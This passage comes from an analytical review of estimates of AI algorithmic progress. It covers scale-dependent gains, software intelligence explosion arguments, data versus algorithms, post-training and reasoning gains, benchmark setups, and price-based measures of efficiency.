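The accounting could also understate the role of scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. These designs are also harder to test. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which describes an earlier set of experiments, left out a full mixture-of-experts design because the researchers didn't have enough compute.

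All these results measure how well models predict text after the main training run, so they leave out post-training. They also count only operations. Several components with tiny gains were useful because they kept large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment on a model of 29 million parameters can't show.

### How one invention produces several rates

When the curves for the old and new methods have different slopes, the rate of progress depends on where one measures it. In an invented example with no maximum score, an old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a new method gains 15, and both score 30 at 10^18 FLOP.

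| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with the old method | Score with the new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 10^22 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 10^24 | 90 | 120 | 1,000 |

Nobody improves the new method after it is invented. Even so, for a company whose training runs grow fourfold every year, the method's advantage over the old one doubles every year. A university group that always trains with 10^20 FLOP gets a single tenfold gain. Researchers who test the new method at 10^18 FLOP will see no benefit, so they may well discard it.

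The choice of reference method has just as large an effect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their rate of progress by that comparison is zero. The 63% trend could therefore continue even if next year's methods were no better than this year's.

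Forethought repeated the calculation for developers who never increase their compute. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain over the LSTM between 2017 and 2025 is 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, so efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

If most gains appear only in larger training runs, rules that limit the size of runs would also slow software progress. Such rules should therefore stay effective for longer than a steady yearly fall in compute requirements would suggest, and governments would have less need to restrict research into algorithms. Forethought is pessimistic about plans to slow algorithmic research while training runs keep growing, because scale makes good methods easier to notice. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat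 an LSTM at today's sizes.

### Whether AI research could speed itself up

An AI system that could do AI research might improve its own software, then use the better software to do better research. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends in many models on a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last even with a fixed stock of chips, causing a software intelligence explosion. Researchers estimate r from a period when compute was growing quickly. Scale-dependent methods became more valuable as compute grew, but they would not gain value this way during an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, so estimates based on past data would be too high.

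Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. He uses made-up numbers to compare two ways a company could calculate a year's gain. In one, the company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this.

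For the second calculation, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is a factor of 2.5. This is the right figure for an intelligence explosion, since the calculation assumes no growth in compute.

Both calculations use a reference method that is only a year old. The company used Transformers in both years, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect either answer. Davidson believes that companies actually compare their methods every few months. Compute grows less in that time, so the two answers should be even closer, and he concludes that scale dependence probably wouldn't slow an explosion significantly.

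His argument weakens the objection a good deal, but a modest correction could still change whether r is above or below 1. Since r depends on growth rates, one has to compare the logarithms of the gains. Replacing 3.3 with 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter, so an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Ho points out that published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. More frequent comparisons would make the correction smaller, but Davidson is guessing that companies make them, and he asks companies to publish the figures needed to check.

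Scale dependence might even make an explosion more likely. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new methods worth finding. If AI took over research after training runs had grown far beyond today's, it might have many such methods left to discover. This is speculative, because researchers can learn little from experience with methods at one scale about how many others work only at a larger one.

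### Better data or better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks better data accounts for most algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Llama 2 with Qwen3, a newer family of models from Alibaba. He describes their architecture and training setup as practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better. The main difference, in his view, is that Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger dataset with huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

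He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, apparently mostly from large AI developers. Experts write questions and example answers for the two companies, and other suppliers build copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb where models can practise using a browser. AI companies presumably wouldn't pay for all this if it did nothing, but the spending doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

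Millidge admits that he is relying on experience and calls his evidence "theoretically just vibes". His comparison of Llama 2 and Qwen3 has some of the same problems as other comparisons of past models, since the two differ in more than their data. Ho, writing in early 2026, adds that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can.

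Millidge takes better data to mean data that resembles the tasks people care about or, as he puts it more cynically, the evaluations. He expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests. Part of the gain from better data may therefore come from tuning to benchmarks, which makes scores an unreliable guide to performance on other tasks.

Researchers can't measure the effect of a new dataset with an ordinary ablation, because the test loss depends on which text they choose for the test. For example, a model trained on textbooks will predict textbooks better than forum posts. Researchers have to compare the models on tasks instead, which makes the results noisier. Millidge proposed training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time, to see whether the new design or the new data helped more.

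*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, describes a very similar experiment. The researchers chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. The recipes ranged from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The oldest dataset contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the newest came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. The researchers used between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP for each run and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

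| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Newer training recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better data contributed clearly more than better recipes in this experiment. The two gains overlap, however, since independent gains would multiply to about 44 (12.0 times 3.7) and the measured total was only about 15. The researchers describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores. But that test used scores at a single compute budget, and effects that add in scores need not multiply in compute.

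The choice of tests probably affects the results a lot. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the 2019 dataset. But the tests were mostly English multiple-choice questions, and training on patents doesn't help much with those. Programming tests would have ranked the datasets differently.

The advantage of better data may also shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected training text. A large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text without much harm, and if developers filter too strictly, they have to train it on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites research in which filtering helped at low compute but became counterproductive as compute grew. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which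 companies now spend heavily on. It mostly compared different selections from the same web pages, and selection alone can improve data only so much.

The factor of 3.7 also understates how much the recipes helped large models. The researchers argue that new designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing the numerical failures and memory shortages that would otherwise have stopped them. If so, dividing credit according to compute saved gives algorithms slightly too little.

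Synthetic data makes the division between data and algorithms unclear. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic improvement, because a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero generated all its training data by playing Go against itself, so whether its success is credited to data or to algorithms depends on how the two are defined.

### Byrnes's audit

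Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five other components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and perhaps 2 for newer tricks they didn't examine. His 30% is close to the 24% a year for training recipes in the later experiment on Patel's site, which used different methods. Both figures are far below the roughly threefold yearly gain in the 2024 paper.

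He puts several other improvements in separate categories. Methods that let models handle long texts seem very important to him, but he found no good way to quantify their effect. Engineering optimisations can make a careless first version run perhaps twenty times faster, but the gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. Better data also helps, but he can't estimate how much.

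As a check, he used nanochat, Karpathy's cheap equivalent of GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's chips, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy needed three hours on eight newer chips, which cost $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold difference might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
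| Better data | 8 | 1.35 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 | 1.14 |

Only the total comes from actual costs. Byrnes based the hardware factor on a published trend and chose the others so that each was plausible and all of them together multiplied to 600. The check shows that his account could be right, but the total would be the same if the factors for data and algorithms were swapped. Someone could learn more by training nanochat on GPT-2's data, or GPT-2's design on the new data.

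Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, asked for corrections and got many. One detailed reply listed over a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, an optimisation procedure called Muon, is worth about a factor of 2 by itself, according to the reply. Gundlach answered that these techniques came after mid-2023, where the period of his study ends. That is a fair defence, but it also means the study can't show how fast methods have improved since then. After the discussion, Byrnes raised his own estimate, which had been between 3 and 5, to 10.

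The same reply objected to an earlier version of Byrnes's essay that allowed for up to a 20-fold gain from engineering optimisations. Large training runs between 2019 and 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, which leaves room for less than a twofold gain. Byrnes accepted the data and rewrote that part, adding that engineers have to work hard just to keep the share of capacity used steady.

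Byrnes was less impressed by the reply's comparison of Gopher with two later but less efficient model families. DeepMind trained Gopher on data with about 20 times as much text from books as the other families' data. Gopher's greater efficiency could therefore be evidence that data matters, though he thinks better settings or unpublished methods at DeepMind could also explain it.

Other readers asked whether the experiments behind his estimate were too small to detect the gains that matter in large models. Byrnes agreed that the accounting probably has some errors. It had already seemed too complete to him, because Gundlach and colleagues explained nearly all of the 2024 paper's gain without counting the methods for long texts, which should have contributed something.

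## Estimates for fine-tuning, tools and reasoning

Retraining experiments have mostly covered the main training run, and records of past models reflect post-training only as far as benchmarks detect it. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues is the main attempt to individually measure the improvements made after that run. They used published results, rather than new experiments, on fourteen techniques that improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning, prompts, tools, scaffolds and ways of choosing among several answers, and estimated compute-equivalent gains where the data allowed.

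### Verification, step by step

One of the techniques is verification, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues described in 2021. A language model attempts 7,500 school mathematics problems, 100 times each. The researchers then fine-tune a copy of the model, called the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct. For each new problem, the original model writes 100 solutions, the verifier rates them, and the system submits the highest-rated one.

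To estimate the gain, Davidson and colleagues looked for a case where a small model with the technique beat a larger model without it. A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a verifier solved more problems than the 175-billion-parameter version, which Cobbe's team had fine-tuned directly on correct solutions. Both models had trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute. The verifier therefore improved performance by at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. The gain could be higher, because nobody tested how large a model without a verifier would have to be to beat the smaller one.

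Training the verifier took very little compute. Its training data came to 7,500 × 100 solutions of about 200 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or about 150 million tokens. GPT-3's main training run used 300 billion, so the extra training took about 0.05% as much compute. But using the system takes a lot of compute, because writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much as writing one.

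For techniques without such a pair of models, the researchers used the slope of a scaling curve. For example, a later team raised a mathematics score by 8 points by training a verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution instead of only the final answer. A model with about 200 times as much training compute as the smaller one had scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point improvement was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

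### How much the gains vary

Ho's review for Epoch AI summarises the gain from a single technique as usually 5 to 30 times, but this varied a great deal between tests of the same technique.

| Technique | Largest gain | Gain on other tests | Extra training, as a share of the main run | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20, on facts and arithmetic | none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
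| Retrieval (looking up similar text in a database) | 43, on Wikipedia text | almost none on two tests | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26, on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | about 2 on two tests | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought (asking the model to reason step by step) | over 67, on a letter puzzle | 1.2 to 2 on seven tests | none | about 10 times |
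| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | 1,700, on competition mathematics | about 5 on two tests | 10% | unchanged |

Although Toolformer could call a translation system, its translations did not improve significantly. A forecaster who wants a single number for the gain from tool use has to decide how much of the future work will be translation and how much will be arithmetic.

The largest figures are probably too high. Researchers tend to publish tests on which their technique works well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest gain they could find for each test. Some of the larger models they used for comparison had also trained on too little text for their size, so more compute had helped those models less than it should have. This made the techniques look better. For example, the first chain-of-thought estimates came from Google's PaLM models and were above 9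 on many tests. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with models that probably had a better balance of size and training text, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Those tests also involved less mathematics, so the balance explains only part of the drop.

On the eighth test, a set of algebra questions called Aqua, step-by-step reasoning raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. But the calculation gave 0.05, which would mean that the reasoning did as much harm as removing 95% of the training compute. The error arose because the larger model did worse than the smaller one on Aqua without step-by-step reasoning, so the scaling curve sloped downward and the formula treated a higher score as a loss of compute.

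### Why the gains do not multiply

If their gains multiplied, ten techniques with a gain of 5 each would together give 5^10, or nearly ten million. It is implausible that a handful of prompts and fine-tuning runs improved GPT-4 as much as ten million times its training compute would have. When the scaling curve is a straight line, two gains multiply only if the points they add to the score also add up. Often they don't, because two techniques can fix the same mistake, such as an arithmetic error that either a calculator or a verifier would catch.

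The developers of AlphaCode, a code-writing system, reported results as they added six techniques one after another. The share of problems that a 1-billion-parameter model solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the six techniques lowered it slightly when added. With all six, a 300-million-parameter model solved 7.5%, a little more than the larger model solved with none. This implies a combined gain of about 6, whereas six gains of 5 would multiply to over 15,000.

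A second technique sometimes adds far more than expected. Minerva, the model behind the scientific-text row in the table, also used majority voting, which means generating many answers and submitting the most common. Voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on school mathematics problems, and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on competition mathematics. Davidson and colleagues think some of these figures are implausible and attribute them to the straight line they fitted to the scaling curve.

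Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn such estimates into a yearly rate. They first reduced each gain to what they thought it would be on an average task, then discounted it for overlap with older techniques. For example, they gave Toolformer a gain of 7 on its own. Since it overlaps with earlier tools, they raised 7 to the power of 0.3 to get about 1.8, then multiplied the running total for tools by 1.8.

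They then had to combine five categories of technique, with total gains of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. These multiply to about 860 million. Their formula counts the largest in full and discounts each of the others more heavily than the last:

total gain = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴)

M is a number between 0 and 1 for how well the categories combine, and they had to guess it.

| M | Total gain by late 2023 | Estimated factor a year |
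|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 4 |
| 0.6 (their choice) | about 45,000 | 10 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 40 |

Changing one constant that Lifland and colleagues guessed changes the total by a factor of 2,000. They ask readers not to take the yearly figure too seriously, and say that experiments on combinations of techniques are badly needed. There is little published evidence to replace their guess. In the one case they examined closely, a question-answering test, the scaffold LATS added 39 points and an older scaffold added 9, while the two together added 49. If they read those results correctly, the gains multiplied in full. It would be rash to generalise from this case, because points can't keep adding up as a score approaches 100.

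### Techniques that need a strong model

Many techniques do little or nothing for small models. Solved examples in the prompt barely helped the smallest versions of GPT-3, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, even if somebody had thought of it in 2019. In such cases the improvement requires both the technique and the larger model, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between software and compute.

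Better base models can also gain less from fine-tuning. According to Lifland and colleagues, OpenAI has said that GPT-4 benefited less from it than GPT-3.5 did. They also expect a limit to how much a given base model can be improved. For example, they say it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming by improving only what happens after the main training run. A yearly rate measured while base models keep improving may therefore be too high for a model that has stopped changing, such as one that has been stolen or publicly released.

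### Paying again with every answer

A technique that uses more inference compute partly shifts hardware use from training to inference. The small GPT-3 with a verifier needed 26 times less training compute than the model it was compared with, but nearly eight times as much compute for each question. A rough calculation from the models' sizes suggests that the extra inference compute would cancel out the training savings after about 600 million questions, a number a popular chatbot could reach quickly.

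In another AlphaCode result, nearly all of the gain came from extra computing. A 300-million-parameter model that wrote a million candidate programs for each problem beat a 9-billion-parameter model that wrote a thousand. The larger model had used about 100 times as much training compute, so drawing more samples, the only change, was worth more than that 100-fold increase. Each sample took less compute with the smaller model, but that model still used over 30 times as much compute per problem.

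Whether to count this as software progress depends on the purpose of the estimate. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous even once can mostly ignore inference compute, because a single use takes very little compared with training. A company with a fixed stock of chips and millions of users has to account for it, because a 200-fold increase in compute per answer cuts the number of answers it can produce by a factor of 200.

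### What reasoning training added

OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first reasoning model, a type that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as this training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate the compute needed to reach o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1. For two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

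The Claude estimate relies on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Both estimates also come from tests with answers that are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of a wider set of benchmarks. For example, reasoning models were hardly any better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction.

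Ho and Berg attributed about half of the Claude gain to the training and half to the longer answers, by comparing the new model with its extended reasoning off and on. But even with it off, the new model wrote two to three times as much as the old one. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* used the same data to estimate how the new model would have scored if it had written only as much as the old one.

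| Test | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

If a tenfold gain were split in these proportions on a logarithmic scale, only a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 would come without a higher cost per answer. Some of the longest answers cost 30 times as much as the old model's.

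Ord's correction convincingly explains where the points came from, but it doesn't show that the rest came only from buying more hardware time. The training taught the model to make good use of 30 times as much reasoning. A method that turns extra compute into better answers is a real improvement in software, even if the user has to pay for the compute. The clearest approach would be to publish two gains for every reasoning model, one at equal cost per answer and one with no limit on cost.

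### How reinforcement learning scales

A yearly rate for post-training would require compute figures that most developers don't publish, though a figure is available for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of the compute of its main training run. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased this kind of compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Two tenfold increases from 3.75% would make post-training almost four times as large as the main run. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* therefore predicted that such rapid growth would reach the limits of total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then slow to about fourfold a year. Some of the rapid progress in reasoning after 2024 was probably due to this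 growth in compute. Estimates from past models mostly leave this compute out, so they credit its effect to software.

Better methods clearly mattered as well. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the developers of the small open model OLMoE raised its average score from 35 to 48 by redoing the post-training while leaving most of the original training unchanged. But readers can't tell from a higher score alone how much of the gain came from better methods rather than additional compute or data.

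Ho found one published yearly rate for post-training, a factor of 3 in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Anthropic calls this an "informal estimate" and doesn't explain it, so its agreement with the well-known figure of 3 for the main training run is only weak confirmation.

Khatri and colleagues did the kind of controlled experiment that is missing elsewhere. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time training models by reinforcement learning, mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and found that the results followed an S-shaped curve:

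R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R₀ is the share it solves before that training. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes to the method only helped the model approach the same ceiling faster, and these have an ordinary compute-equivalent gain. Others raised the ceiling. For example, doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. To see how a higher ceiling affects the gain, suppose both versions start from zero and have the same midpoint, with B equal to 1.

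| Compute, in multiples of the midpoint | Score with the fix | Compute needed without it | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 44 | 8.7 |
| 6 | 0.52 | no amount would suffice | no finite value |

The same small fix has a gain of 1.4 in a short run and an infinite gain in a long one. Khatri and colleagues also found methods that looked better at first but ended up worse. Training with shorter reasoning, for instance, gave faster early progress than training with longer reasoning but led to a lower performance ceiling.

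These experiments also show that gains overlap. When the researchers combined their best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. The precision fix was valuable on its own but made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Using a larger base model made a large difference, overtaking the small model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

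### The same model with two setups

The clearest recent example of a scaffold's effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The official test program discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the same model with its earlier reasoning kept and with long histories summarised instead of cut off.

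ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports results for two setups. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses, while the adapted one preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9%, adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100%, adapted |
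| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, with Strands Agents' own program |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The second uses ARC Prize's figures, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The third comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the newer Astra scored 7.6 points higher than the older one. Changing the setup added about 30 points to the newer model's score and about 37 to the older one's.

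Unlike verification, which costs more to run, this improvement reduced the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra from $26,000 with the standard setup to $19,000 with the adapted one, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again. Extra inference compute therefore can't explain the higher score.

Nobody can confidently convert the 30 points into compute, because there is no public data on how steeply scores in the standard setup rise with training compute, or on whether they would ever reach 100% for a model that keeps losing its reasoning.

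The 30 points may also not be progress at all. OpenAI argues that any benchmark measures the setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied in July that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable. A fixed setup is better for comparing models over time, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do for customers whose software already preserves its reasoning. For them, part of the difference reflects a handicap in the test rather than a new invention. With the adapted setup, however, the benchmark is already saturated.

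### Whether a common unit is worth having

Byrnes leaves most of these improvements out of his efficiency estimates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he accepts that they are important but doesn't think they support claims that the compute needed for a given result falls by a steady factor each year. This criticism of such claims seems right, because adding a large estimated gain from web browsers to a rate estimated from text prediction would not make the rate more accurate.

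A forecaster who leaves these improvements out of a model based on effective compute is assuming that their gain is 1, which is surely too low. Davidson and colleagues wanted a common unit because nobody can say whether ten more points on a mathematics test are worth more than ten more on a test of knowledge. They chose training compute because it improves performance on most tasks. They admit that this makes narrow techniques look too good, since a fivefold gain from a calculator helps with arithmetic, while five times the training compute helps with nearly everything. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the collection as a whole is informative.

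Lifland and colleagues started with the same unit but came to doubt it. They suggest comparing GPT-4 with internet access to an imagined GPT-6 without it, on tasks that involve using the internet. GPT-6 would probably do worse, however good it was. They think the unit has some value for small changes, but recommend that most future work track raw performance.

New abilities have no older scaling curve to compare with, so it seems better for a forecaster to keep the model and the tasks fixed, add each year's new techniques, and record the score and the cost of getting it. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra already have this form, and they don't require guessing how a much larger model would have done.

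## Evidence from prices

ARC Prize publishes the cost of each test along with the score. Researchers can calculate a similar cost for any model sold through an API by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens the model uses on a test. Developers often keep training compute secret, but they have to post a price. If a later model reaches the same score for a tenth of the cost, better software may be the reason.

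Prices reflect two things that training compute misses. They include the benefits of post-training, and they include the inference compute that a method needs.

### What else moves a price

The price of an answer is roughly a product of three factors:

price = N × H × M

N is the number of operations the model needs for the answer, H is the seller's cost per operation, and M is the markup. M is 1 if the seller just covers its running costs and less than 1 if it sells at a loss. Software progress mainly lowers N. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes how developers do this by distilling large models into small ones, training models to reason more briefly, and finding more efficient ways to run the same model.

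Better chips lower H, and competition lowers M. Martindale's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* (2026) linked that summer's crash in token prices to competition between models. M can also fall below 1, because a company with enough money from investors can sell at a loss for years.

Posted prices may also differ from what customers pay. Large buyers negotiate discounts, and many companies charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait.

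Prices are weak evidence of how much compute it takes to train a model. Suppose a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text, and the new model performs as well as the old one. Running the new model takes half as many operations per token, so the price can fall by half, although training took twice as much compute. Software has then improved as measured by price but worsened as measured by training compute.

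### The cheapest way to reach a score

Epoch AI first estimated, using prices per token, that the price of matching a given model's performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. It later called this poor evidence on reasoning models, because the estimate didn't account for how many tokens they use.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) estimated the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year (0.53^4), which is a reduction by a factor of about 13.

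*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an example from GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. An OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, about 725 times less. The price therefore fell roughly 80-fold a year, far faster than the average. It is unclear which OpenAI model this was. Roodman and Bye call it o3 and date it to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini that day and the full o3 in April. If Roodman and Bye priced the full o3, the same fall took about 15 months.

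The rate depends heavily on how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the cost falls by 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. The figure of 13 averages over old and new levels of performance, so a different mix would give a different rate. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, some of the early fall is a shrinking markup.

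The rate also varies between tests. Costs fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year on games and 16 to 19 a year on mathematics. On FrontierMath, they hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

### Taking out chips and competition

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments comparing LSTMs with Transformers, has also tried to separate software from the other causes of falling prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and combined them with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a test. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then fitted the equation

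log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ × t

where s is the model's score and t is time in years. The coefficient β₂ shows how fast cost changes at a constant score, and e^(−β₂) is the factor by which it falls each year.

To remove the effect of competition, the researchers repeated the calculation with open-weight models only. Any company with the right chips can run these models and sell access to them, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. The researchers then divided the result by 1.43, their figure for how many times cheaper computing becomes each year.

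| Step | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models that passed the filter | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Open-weight models, after dividing by 1.43 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

That leaves a factor of about 3 a year for software, including better data and distillation. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 for the science test and about 1.4 to 8 for the mathematics test. There was too little data on open-weight models to do the calculation for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test.

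The hardware figure may be slightly too high. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of computing falls by 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. But the title of the source they cite describes a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise their estimates to about 3.5 and 3.6.

The choice of models matters much more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. That is less than the improvement in chips, so the same subtraction would imply that software got worse. On the mathematics test, the remaining factor was 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the factor of 3 describes the best offers on the market, not typical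 ones.

Nobody has done the same subtraction for Roodman's factor of 13, but a deliberately extreme example shows roughly how much margins could explain. If sellers had gone from charging five times their running costs to half of them, prices would have fallen tenfold for that reason alone, which over three years is about 2.2 times a year. Dividing 13 by 2.2 and by 1.43 leaves a factor of about 4. Changes in margins can easily distort a comparison over a few months, but they can't explain most of such a fast fall over several years.

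### Pricing the whole market

Statistical agencies have long had a similar problem with computers, which improve every year while their prices stay about the same. The usual way to track software prices is a matched-model index, which compares each product's price with its own price a month earlier. If companies sell better models at the old prices, this index hardly changes.

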